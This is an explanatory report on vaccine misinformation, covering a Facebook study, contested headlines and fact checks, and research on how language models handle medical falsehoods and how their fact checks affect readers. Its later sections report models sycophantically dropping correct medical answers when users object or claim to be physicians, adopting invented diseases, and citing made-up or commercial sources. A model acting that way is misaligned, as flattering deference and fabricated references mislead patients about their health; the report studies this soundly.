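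This let them estimate the effect of headlines they had never tested. They used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the persuasive effect of 13,206 vaccine links that were popular between January and March 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link. The last row of the table converts their estimates into numbers of people, out of roughly 233 million US users.

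| | Links flagged by fact-checkers | Unflagged vaccine-skeptical links |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million, or 0.3% of 2.7 billion | Hundreds of millions |
| Estimated fall in vaccination intentions per user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |
| Equivalent number of people | About 117,000 | About 5.3 million |

The unflagged links did 46 times as much damage as the flagged ones. The flagged links were more persuasive per view, but they received only about one view for every 27 users in three months.

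In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gives a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate that about 3 million people might have gotten vaccinated if they hadn't seen the unflagged content. That is a bit more than half of the 5.3 million, which implies that many of the people who wavered got the shot anyway.

### How firm is the 46-fold gap?

The experiments measured intentions and asked participants to read each headline, whereas many people on Facebook scroll past. This probably inflates the estimates for both kinds of link, which matters a great deal for the 3 million figure but much less for the ratio between the two estimates.

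The extrapolation is a bigger worry for the ratio. Allen, Watts and Rand tested about one headline for every hundred links in the data, and most of the damage they attribute to unflagged links comes from small effects multiplied by very large audiences. If the true effect of those milder headlines were half what the model predicts, the gap would shrink from 46-fold to 23-fold, so only a very large error would close it.

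Unflagged links can also be false, because fact-checkers can't check everything, and a perfect detector would catch the falsehoods they missed. MIT Sloan reports that websites rated as having low credibility received 5.1% of the views, or about 138 million. The flagged links did about 1.3 points of harm per view (0.05 points per user, from 0.037 views per user). If every link from the low-credibility sites were false and just as persuasive, those links would account for about 0.8 points, or a third of the total. This estimate is generous, since such sites also publish accurate stories and harmless ones. So a perfect detector could probably reach between 2% and a third of the total harm from all the links.

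The flagged links might have done more harm without fact-checkers. Facebook showed posts rated false to fewer people, so the 0.05 points are the harm that remained after moderation, and fact-checking may explain some of the gap.

An average per user also doesn't show who was affected. Allen and Rand themselves write, in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, that outright fake news is concentrated among a small minority of extreme users. Diseases like measles spread through clusters of unvaccinated families, so a few thousand firmly convinced people in one town could matter more than the same number spread across the country.

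Finally, the study covers links on one platform in one country, during the first three months of a new vaccine. It leaves out videos, pictures and posts without a link, which make up a lot of the discussion about vaccines. The figure of 46 may not apply to the MMR vaccine in 2026.

The study has nonetheless influenced how psychologists define the problem. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association's 2025 statement, defines misinformation as anything "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading" and uses the most-viewed story in the Facebook data as its example. The statement is not quite independent support for the study, because its lead editor, Sander van der Linden, co-wrote the commentary that Science ran alongside the study, van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2024), *A broader view of misinformation reveals potential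 for intervention*.

### The doctor in Miami Beach

Gregory Michael, a 56-year-old obstetrician, died on January 3, 2021, about two weeks after his first dose of Pfizer's vaccine. The South Florida Sun Sentinel reported his death, and the Chicago Tribune republished the story under a headline that began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine". The rest of the headline was about the CDC's investigation.

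Nearly 54 million Facebook users in the US saw the Tribune's link by the end of March, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021). Allen, Watts and Rand count 54.9 million views, more than six times the views of all the flagged links combined. Facebook had prepared a report showing that this was its most-viewed link of the quarter, but withheld the report until The New York Times found out. Its spokesman Andy Stone argued that the story showed "just how difficult it is to define misinformation".

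A perfect detector of falsehoods would not flag the headline, because Michael did die two weeks after being vaccinated and the CDC was investigating. The article was also accurate, and it noted that nobody had found a link between the vaccine and his death.

In April, the medical examiner's office concluded that Michael had died of complications of immune thrombocytopenia, a disorder that can stop blood from clotting. It classed the death as natural and found "no medical certainty" that the shot had caused the disorder, which leaves open whether it did. ClickOrlando's *Florida doctor died of natural cause, not from vaccine* (2021) reported this correctly, but its headline claimed more than the evidence showed. A strict detector could therefore flag this reassuring headline and pass the alarming one.

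It's also hard to blame the harm on a single article. Michigan Public cites an NPR analysis which found that on almost half the days of early 2021, a story about somebody dying after a shot was among the most popular vaccine stories on social media. Each story could be accurate while together they gave readers a very wrong idea of how often such deaths happen. Wardle (2023), in *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, argues that researchers are so busy "labeling the dots" that they miss the pattern, and a detector that scores one post at a time would miss it too.

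### Judging what a headline implies

To object to the Tribune's headline, software has to work out what readers will conclude from it, which is roughly that the vaccine killed a healthy man and could kill them. A current language model can easily write out that conclusion. Deciding how much of the article to consider is harder. Software that reads the whole text might classify it as balanced, but Walsh reports in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* that more than 90% of people on social media read only the headline.

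The software then has to check the implied claim, which nobody could do in January 2021. The strongest label it could have justified was "unproven", which would also have fit the CDC's own position.

A detector could instead look for missing context. Facebook had a label for this, and *Facebook troubles at the ministry of truth* (Cohen, 2021) quotes the company's examples, which are fairly easy to detect. One is a video clip that cuts the "if" from "I would support this candidate if". Software can compare the clip with the full recording, but the doctor's story has no fuller version. Readers needed to know how often people die by coincidence soon after a vaccination. About 0.8% of American men aged 56 die in a given year, so if a million of them get any vaccine, about 300 will die within two weeks regardless, though fewer if all of them are healthy. Every news story leaves out most of the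 context, so the software would have to identify which omission changes the reader's mind.

Allen and Rand suggest in Scientific American that researchers could define "misleading" by experiment, measuring how a text changes people's beliefs. The results would depend heavily on which belief they measured. In April 2021, US regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots. Headlines about the pause were true and necessary, but they presumably put people off vaccination. A test that penalised any headline that lowered vaccination intentions would have penalised them.

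A better test would ask readers to estimate the risk before and after they see a headline. Suppose their estimate of the chance that a vaccine kills a healthy adult rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, while the best evidence puts it below 1 in a million. The headline has misled them, whatever its wording. An accurate report on a rare side effect would move their estimates closer to the evidence. The test needs volunteers for each headline and an already measured risk, so it can't work for every post or in the first days of a scare. It might work for the biggest stories once there is good evidence, because a single link got about 2% of all the vaccine views in the Facebook data.

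### Facebook's label on the BMJ

The opposite mistake is to flag something true. On November 2, 2021, the medical journal BMJ published an investigation by the journalist Paul Thacker into Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the 153 sites in the trial of Pfizer's vaccine. Brook Jackson, who had worked there for two weeks, provided documents about poor monitoring of patients, mislabelled samples and possible falsification of data. About a week later, people who had shared the article on Facebook began to see a notice that it was "missing context" and could be misleading.

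The label came from Lead Stories, a fact-checking company that Meta, Facebook's owner, pays for this work. The fact check was Miller (2021), *The British Medical Journal Did NOT Reveal Disqualifying And Ignored Reports*. In the journal's account, *Facebook versus the BMJ*, Coombes and Davies (2022) object that Lead Stories found no errors in the investigation but still called the BMJ a "news blog", stamped "Flaws Reviewed" on a picture of the article and published the check at a web address containing "hoax-alert". The check also mentioned tweets about vaccines that Jackson had posted after the investigation came out. The editors wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling the check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible".

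Lead Stories never claimed that the article was false. Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, complains that the headline referred to "Pfizer's vaccine trial" without saying that the problems concerned three of 153 sites. Thacker had also not included replies from Pfizer or Ventavia. Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) collects posts by people who concluded that the whole trial was fraudulent, and a French politician cited the article in calling for the vaccine's suspension. *Context Matters* illustrates how true statements can mislead with an invented news item about a man seen holding an axe near a deadly house fire, who turns out to be a fireman.

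The missing number of sites mattered. The main trial result rested on 8 cases of COVID-19 among vaccinated people and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%. Even if the three sites had overlooked ten more cases among the vaccinated, efficacy would still have been about 89%. But the BMJ had reported that a contractor ran its part of the trial badly, which the public had good reason to know, and had not claimed that the vaccine didn't work. Lead Stories used a headline that denied something the BMJ hadn't written. A note reading "these allegations concern 3 of 153 sites" would have dealt with most of the confusion.

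The two sides also disagree about whether the label did any harm. Lead Stories points out that "Missing Context" was the mildest rating available, that it added information without removing any, and that the article had more than 120,000 likes, shares and comments. That total doesn't show how many people the label put off, since the article had a week to spread before the label appeared. Some readers told the BMJ they couldn't share the article at all. Facebook warned others that people who repeatedly shared "false information" might have their posts moved lower in the news feed. In a private group for people with long-term neurological problems after vaccination, Facebook told the administrators that a post linking to the article was "partly false", a harsher rating than Lead Stories' own. Lead Stories' editor in chief conceded that Facebook's messages could sound "overly aggressive and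 scary".

A professor of science policy at University College London interviewed both sides for *Viral Suppression*. The professor faulted Lead Stories for adding the label without first suggesting changes, and the BMJ for never issuing a statement clarifying that its article was about the oversight of trials and not the vaccine's effectiveness.

Software would have had difficulty doing even as well as Lead Stories did. Miller's team phoned or wrote to Pfizer, Ventavia and the FDA. When Ventavia claimed that Jackson hadn't worked on the Pfizer trial, Jackson produced a letter welcoming her to the trial team. A retrieval system searching the web on the day of publication would have found the BMJ's article and many heated reactions to it.

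### The price of a wider net

To reach the other 98% of the harm, or even the two thirds left over under the generous guess, a platform has to act on content that isn't false. A 2023 survey of 150 misinformation researchers found that they often disagreed about which kinds of content count as misinformation, according to a Science magazine report on the Pulitzer Center's website. The Brazilian doctors disagreed about almost a third of their messages, and judging what a reader will infer from an accurate article is harder than judging most of those messages. Because most posts are harmless, a vaguer target would also lead to many more wrong flags.

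Even the narrower policy affected people it was not aimed at. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) found that Facebook's removals reduced the number of anti-vaccine posts but also took down pro-vaccine content. Engagement with the remaining anti-vaccine posts repeatedly returned to its earlier level, and those posts became more misinformative. In October 2021 Instagram, which Meta also owns, warned users who tried to tag Cochrane that the organisation, which reviews medical evidence, had posted false content. Cochrane suspects that somebody reported it because of its review of ivermectin, a drug wrongly promoted as a COVID-19 cure.

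When the BMJ appealed to Meta, the company sent it back to Lead Stories, which had already refused to change its verdict. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told the BMJ that labels were far better than deletion, but she worried about their effect on legitimate sources. The people in that private group probably already believed that somebody was hiding the dangers of vaccines, so a notice calling a medical journal's article "partly false" is unlikely to have changed their minds.

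Allen told Walsh that society may decide the lost vaccinations are "an acceptable trade-off" for free expression, but that it previously had no estimate of how many there were. How much a detector would restrict speech depends heavily on what happens after it flags a story. Deleting the Tribune's story would have kept 54 million people from reading accurate news and from seeing that the CDC was investigating. Adding a sentence on coincidental deaths would have restricted speech much less, and a human editor could have written it, because the most-viewed stories are few enough to read.

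These measures can't reach most private messages. Facebook can read posts in private groups, as the administrators of the neurological group found out, but WhatsApp chats are end-to-end encrypted. Only their members can read them, so the company can't run a detector on its servers. A rumour in a family chat gets checked only if somebody there copies it out and asks, and the relative who believes it is the least likely to do so.

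## Do language models recognise medical falsehoods or repeat them?

When someone pastes a rumour about measles shots into a chatbot, it needs to give accurate information and keep its answer when the user replies that a cousin who is a nurse disagrees. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so it makes sense to test them separately.

### What models know about vaccines

*Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on VaxEval, a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. The models answered 86.0% of questions correctly in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 each scored about 90% overall, and GPT-3.5 scored lowest, at 77.9%. Scores also varied by question type.

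| Type of question | Share of the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Myths and corrections | 7% | 93.0% |
| Effectiveness and benefits | 15% | 86.3% |
| Safety and side effects | 13% | 85.0% |
| Cost and access | 4% | 82.6% |
| Dosing and recommendations | 42% | 82.5% |
| Types of vaccine and basic facts | 11% | 82.5% |

The models did best on myths and made two and a half times as many mistakes per question on dosing, so a test made only of myths overstates a model's accuracy on vaccine questions.

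Chen and colleagues also sorted 150 of the wrong answers by type. About half were too general for questions that depended on a rule for one vaccine. Another 48 got a specific rule wrong, such as the interval between doses, the eligible age or a reason not to vaccinate. One recommended two doses to people aged 15 and over who need three. Another missed that pregnant women shouldn't get live vaccines such as MMR. Neither answer resembles anything on a list of vaccine myths, so a detector would probably miss both.

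The evidence for a gap between languages is weaker than it looks. The questions differed between languages, and when Chen and colleagues put the same 100 questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, they found no significant difference between English and Chinese. The averages also combine three styles of prompt. With plain zero-shot questions, the models got 90.3% right in Spanish and 85.0% in English. When the prompt told them to reason step by step, the Spanish score fell to 70.6%, which is the only reason Spanish ends up below English overall. Reasoning itself seems unlikely to have caused such a large drop. Perhaps the scoring software had trouble finding the chosen option in a longer answer.

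The newest models in VaxEval, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, date from early 2025. In a more recent test from Warsaw, *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) put 90 multiple-choice questions from a Polish public health website to four free chatbots in late March 2026, in Polish and without logging in. Gemini 3 got 88 right, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87, Copilot 83 and ChatGPT-5.3 77. Copilot also ran on a version of GPT-5.3, and its six-question lead over ChatGPT could easily be due to chance.

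Ten of the 25 mistakes concerned COVID-19 vaccines for children or which vaccines Poland requires and recommends. National rules change, and the questions dated from May 2025, so a chatbot may have lost a point for having newer information. All four chatbots picked the wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine, so that question may be flawed. ChatGPT and Copilot also failed a question about whether the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines causes long-term side effects. That mistake is more worrying because anti-vaccine campaigners often raise the subject.

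People usually ask chatbots open questions rather than multiple-choice ones. When Siebielec and Raciborski asked two open questions, they judged the answers correct but too vague to rely on alone. Chatbots can do much worse when an open question leans towards a false answer. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots ten such questions in each of five subjects, and half of the answers had problems, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, according to beSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026).

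### A falsehood in a doctor's note

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested whether models notice medical falsehoods in a text. Their study, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, covered 20 models, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Two physicians inserted one made-up recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, the summaries that hospitals write when patients leave. The researchers also used 140 health myths from online forums and 300 short invented cases. Each model had to identify anything medically wrong or fabricated.

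HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that language models accepted the falsehood in 31.7% of 158,000 neutrally worded prompts. They accepted 46.1% of the falsehoods in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from social media. One altered discharge note told patients who were bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted it. A patient who did that instead of going to an emergency room could die. Several models also endorsed a forum claim about rectal garlic.

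One likely reason hospital notes fool models more often is the text that models learn from. Recommendations in hospital notes are nearly always sound, and the sentences after them are written on that assumption, whereas a miracle cure on a forum often has a reply calling it nonsense. A model trained to predict the next word therefore learns that objections seldom follow confident, formal medical prose. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that for these models the truth of a claim matters less than "how it is written".

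But the two percentages come from different claims, so style may not explain the whole gap. Forum myths are well known, and people have refuted them many times. Nobody had refuted the advice about cold milk, which the physicians had just inserted in the note. Some of the other inserted advice was less striking, such as avoiding citrus before laboratory tests, and a busy doctor might miss that too. A test of style alone would put the same claim in a discharge note and a forum post.

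Omar and colleagues kept the claims the same but reworded the prompt for each in ten ways, each using a familiar kind of bad argument. Appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments raised acceptance of the claims somewhat. The other eight lowered it or made no clear difference, and an appeal to popularity cut it to 11.9%. "Everybody does this" may work as a warning sign because people so often write it before bad advice.

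Larger models usually did better. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) accepted more than 45% of the falsehoods on average, while those with over 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters accepted 63.6%. The weakness of small models is unfortunate for hospitals, because they are the easiest to run on a hospital's own computers, where patients' notes stay private.

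### Eleven official myths

Sycophancy should be easiest to see when the user is sure that a myth is true. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven myths from a list that Germany's public health institute publishes to debunk them. They asked about each myth as a "curious skeptic" who wanted to know whether it was true, and also as a "convinced believer" who claimed that the evidence was clear and experts agreed, then asked the chatbot to compile the evidence.

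Two medical experts, who didn't know which model had written each answer, judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. All five authors work for Pfizer, which has an interest in the subject because it makes vaccines, but they have published the ratings for others to check. The small size of the test seems a bigger problem, because with only 33 answers to the believer, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. The paper also dates the answers to July 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, so either the date or the model's name must be wrong.

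All three models wrote less readable text for the believer, who most needed a plain explanation, than for the skeptic. On the Flesch scale, where a score of 30 or less means a text suits university graduates, Claude averaged 27 for the skeptic and 21 for the believer, GPT-5 36 and 30, and Gemini 38 and 30.

An informal test at the University of Pennsylvania had similar results. In October 2026, with more than 1,000 measles cases in the state that year, a behavioral economics center there asked ChatGPT questions that a doubtful parent might ask. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes the answers but doesn't name the version of ChatGPT. When asked for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine, ChatGPT said it would separate papers on real side effects from papers that others had contradicted or retracted, but then listed none. When asked what a parent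 could tell a doctor to support refusing the vaccine, it suggested bringing the child's medical history. It found a Philadelphia practice that accepts unvaccinated children, but noted that accepting them doesn't mean being willing to sign exemptions. A handful of questions to one chatbot can't show how often it would answer this well.

Neutral questions probably make chatbots look better than they are. *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* points out that hesitant people tend to state a belief instead of asking an open question, so a score from neutral questions may be an upper limit on performance in real use. People also argue with chatbots, but none of the users in the German test did.

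### When the user argues back

A model can have the right fact and still fail to use it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found in 2025 that models complied with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognize the flaw.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested whether models accept false medical claims because they lack the facts or because they give in to the user. They took 500 medical questions with verified answers and wrote a plausible false claim for each. In half of the conditions, the model answered the question first, and the user presented the false claim only if the answer was correct, so a lack of knowledge could not explain a switch to the false claim. In the other half, the first message included the false claim. They ran 1.2 million trials on five models that anyone can download.

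When challenged, the models abandoned a correct answer in 7.0% of trials, with rates ranging from 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. They endorsed the false claim in only 2.5% of trials when it came in the first message. GPT-OSS-120B also judged every answer, including its own, though its verdicts agreed well with those of two human raters. The results varied even more between questions than between models, so a different set of questions could produce very different rates.

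How often the model dropped a correct answer also depended on who the user claimed to be. It did so 9.0% of the time for users who called themselves physicians, 8.2% for medical students, 5.8% for nurses and 5.1% for laypeople. The claims were the same in every case, so these results are cleaner evidence that models defer to medical authority than the discharge notes are.

Fake sources had opposite effects depending on when the user cited them. Citing several in the first message raised the rate of sycophancy from 2.0% to 3.1%, while citing them after the model had answered lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%. The models examined the sources more closely in their written reasoning in the second case, which may explain the drop.

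Ping and colleagues also put the verified answer into the model's instructions, which is roughly what a perfect retrieval system would do. This cut the error rate from 3.7% to 1.3% when the false claim came in the first message, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when the user objected afterwards. Retrieval should therefore help a detector, which reads each post once and gets no objections, more than a chatbot. But a post can also claim to be from a doctor, and in first messages a claim to be a physician raised the error rate from 2.0% to 2.9%.

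A single objection is a fairly mild test. In *MedPRESS* (2026), a simulated patient objects four times, citing personal experience, then friends and family, then articles and videos, and finally challenging the model directly. In one case, the patient doubles up on products that contain acetaminophen, which can destroy the liver in overdose. GPT-OSS-120B, which almost never gave way to the single objection used by Ping and colleagues, gave safe answers for three turns and then agreed with the patient.

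*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest models named in any of these studies. Those two were included because they are what people get from Claude and ChatGPT for free. The nine models diagnosed 1,391 written cases. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a different diagnosis, without adding any symptoms. Some of the diseases the patient insisted on don't exist, such as "Vorliera syndrome".

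When the patient insisted on a real disease similar to the correct one, the models moved it to the top of their list in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, while Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters adopted one in half of conversations, and MedGemma, its medical version, in about a quarter.

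Switching to another real disease isn't always sycophancy, because many of the cases are hard and an unsure model may have good reason to reconsider. In the harder of the two collections the cases came from, OpenAI's o3 had diagnosed only about half correctly. But an invented disease gives a model no reason to reconsider, and Luna still dropped its first diagnosis in 24.0% of those conversations, usually for some third disease. Patients who only expressed doubt, without naming a disease, changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of those who named one. The models seem to respond more to the objection than to what the patient believes.

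Models have probably seen famous myths refuted so often that one confident user doesn't change their answer, which may explain the perfect score on the German myths. Their answers about a dosing interval or an unusual set of symptoms are likely to be easier to sway. If so, a detector that holds firm on famous myths won't necessarily do so on other claims.

### Where the answer comes from

Chatbots that search the web can also repeat a falsehood they find there. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% went to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

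| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Grok did best here, but it had written disinformation in response to 54 of 90 requests in the test by Modi and colleagues, so a chatbot's record on one kind of error does not reliably predict its record on another.

The study counted links, and an answer that links to a clinic isn't necessarily false. But the researchers found that many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims. About a sixth of the commercial links led to clinics offering a different autism therapy. The researchers think these clinics created pages about stem cells just to appear in searches. Someone selling a "vaccine detox" could create pages for the same purpose.

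Chatbots' references can be unreliable, even when they name reputable organizations. In the Warsaw test, both ChatGPT and Copilot recommended the CDC as a source of vaccine information, four months after it had rewritten its page on autism. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found that all the links were to real organizations, but some, particularly the CDC's, no longer worked. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references on rosacea, a skin condition, were invented, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

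Outside medicine, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots had repeated false claims about wars, the royal family and AI-generated images, both before and after it had written about them. When a correction was already online, the chatbots either didn't fetch it or didn't use it. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of those questions, on subjects such as voter ID. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims, but some presented old information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, much like the overgeneral answers in VaxEval.

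### Telling the errors apart

A wrong answer looks the same to the user whatever caused it. Suppose a parent in a town with measles asks whether a two-year-old can have the second MMR dose early. The answer is yes, if at least 28 days have passed since the first. A chatbot that tells the parent to wait until the child is four may have learned only the standard schedule. It may have answered correctly at first, then changed its answer when the parent replied that a friend who is a nurse thought an early dose was dangerous. Or it may have retrieved a page from a clinic that sells single measles shots.

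A tester can find out why a model repeats a medical falsehood by asking the same question in separate chats. If the answer is wrong with web search off and nobody has objected, the model lacks the fact. If the answer is right with search off but wrong with search on, the source probably caused the error. If the answer becomes wrong only after the user objects, the model is deferring to the user. Each chat needs repeating several times because answers vary.

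The fixes differ too, and they can conflict. Searching the web supplies missing facts, which would probably help most with dosing rules, but it also brings in the clinics' pages. A short list of approved sites keeps those out, though almost any list drawn up before November 2025 would have included the CDC's page on autism. Neither fix does much about deference, since models given the right answer in their instructions were only slightly less likely to give way to an objection.

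Deference may be getting rarer, since Sonnet 5 and Luna were the best of the nine models at resisting the patients' claims. But none of these studies lists OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Gemini 4 among the models it tested. A health department that wants to use one of those models to answer parents should run its own tests and include some parents who object more than once.

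## What happens to people when a language model does the correcting?

A parent can read a perfect refutation of the myth that the MMR vaccine causes autism and still skip the shot, so testing a chatbot's answers isn't enough. In May 2026, 29% of American adults told KFF that they used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In a KFF poll that March, about one in five people who had used AI this way gave the cost of seeing a doctor as a major reason, so the chatbot's answer may be the only one some of them get. People also question chatbots on social media. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1.67 million English-language requests for fact checks to two chatbots on X between February and September 2025.

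### Do chatbots create doubters or attract them?

About 20% of adults ask AI for health advice at least weekly. KFF found that 35% of these weekly users thought it probably or definitely true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of adults who never ask AI about health. The gap remained after adjusting for age, race, education and party.

Chatbots might be persuading people to believe the myth. That seems unlikely when someone asks about it directly, since chatbots refute famous vaccine myths almost every time in tests. A sycophantic answer to a leading question could still do some harm. More likely, people who already doubt vaccines ask chatbots about them more often, because a mother who has never worried about the MMR vaccine has little reason to ask. Some chatbot users may also have picked up the myth on social media, and KFF doesn't list social media use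 among the factors it adjusted for.

The poll results could occur even if chatbots reduce belief in the myth. If 44% of people believed it when they started using chatbots weekly, and chatbot answers then led one in five of those believers to change their minds, 35% would still believe it. That is the share KFF found, and chatbot users would still look more misinformed than everyone else. To measure how chatbots affect beliefs, researchers have to choose at random who sees the chatbots' answers.

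### Forty headlines and the ChatGPT of 2023

In an early experiment of this kind, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Within each set of participants, one group saw only the headlines, a second also saw a ChatGPT fact check under each one, a third could click a button to reveal that fact check, and a fourth saw fact checks written by people.

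The researchers wrote to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, as an ordinary user might. They mentioned a claim they had seen that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%) as false and gave uncertain answers about the other two.

Yet people who saw ChatGPT's fact checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower than that of people who saw only the headlines, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points lower to 1 point higher). Discernment was 0.3 points lower in the group with the button. The human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points and discernment in sharing by 9 points, while ChatGPT's left discernment in sharing about the same.

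The table shows how belief changed among people who had to see ChatGPT's verdicts, compared with people who saw none.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.75 points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.12 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |

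Six of the 40 headlines account for most of the 4.5-point drop in discernment. The four true headlines that ChatGPT called false lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points (4/20 × 12.75). The two false headlines it was unsure about raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points (2/20 × 9.12). Together, these six lowered discernment by 3.5 points. The other 34 headlines, including all 18 that ChatGPT correctly called false, made very little difference overall.

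### Why the correct verdicts didn't help

Most of the gain from the human fact checks came from the true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often. Belief in the false headlines barely changed, even though the human fact checks labelled them correctly. People seem to have had more to learn about the true headlines, but ChatGPT confirmed only three of those 20. The 90% figure doesn't reflect this because it covers only the false headlines.

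DeVerna and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT did poorly on the true headlines because they were newer than the false ones, so its training text was less likely to cover them. Its unsure answers also affected readers. A typical one called the story possible but added that the model had no information on whether it had happened. Readers who saw this under a false headline may have taken "possible" as mild support.

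The 18-point gain doesn't measure what a human author adds. The human fact checks opened with a plain verdict and mentioned whether the publisher was trustworthy, which a chatbot could also do. DeVerna and colleagues added the human fact-check group at reviewers' request in spring 2024, a year after the others, when participants had had more time to learn which stories were true.

People also resist good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of people making judgments with help from AI, including one on news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. So they could tell good advice from bad, but only slightly. Yet 69% of the adults who ask AI about health at least monthly told KFF they were confident they could tell true health information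 from false when it came from a chatbot.

Berger and colleagues had a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person to break ties. This led to better decisions than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. This method could suit a team of moderators, but it can't help a parent who has to make up their own mind.

The group that could open ChatGPT's fact checks with a button may help explain KFF's result. About half opened nearly all of the fact checks, and the other half opened only a few. For the false headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false, belief was 29 points higher among people who opened the fact check than among people who didn't. The fact checks are very unlikely to have caused that gap, because they didn't significantly raise belief in those headlines among people who had to see them. People apparently opened fact checks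 on stories they already half believed, and many of them went on believing the stories. Weekly chatbot users who lean toward the autism myth may be doing something similar.

### A newer model with web search

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 705 Americans question a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 about political headlines. The chatbot searched the web, started each answer with a verdict and cited sources. It labelled 80% to 91% of the true headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot version and the study, compared with 15% for ChatGPT in 2023.

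Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by about one point and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8. Wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines by about one point and raised trust in false ones by 0.3 to 0.45. For true headlines, a wrong verdict therefore lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it, so a chatbot that was right only half the time would leave people no better off.

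No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the shift may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. This is hard to fix, because anyone who asks for a verdict and gets one knows which way their rating is supposed to move.

He and colleagues also tested two partisan versions of the chatbot. One searched left-leaning news sites and argued from that perspective, and the other did the same on the right. Whether people saw the chatbot as politically close to them made no difference to how much it lowered their trust in false headlines. When they could choose, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the version on their own side.

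A language model's corrections may work better or worse on health claims than on political headlines. A current model can give a clear verdict on a famous myth. A rumour about a bad vaccine batch is more like the true headlines of 2023, and an honest "nobody has confirmed this" might make some readers believe the rumour more. The same could happen if a chatbot repeats the CDC's line that studies "have not ruled out" a link between infant vaccines and autism, because that is an unsure answer about a claim with no good evidence behind it.

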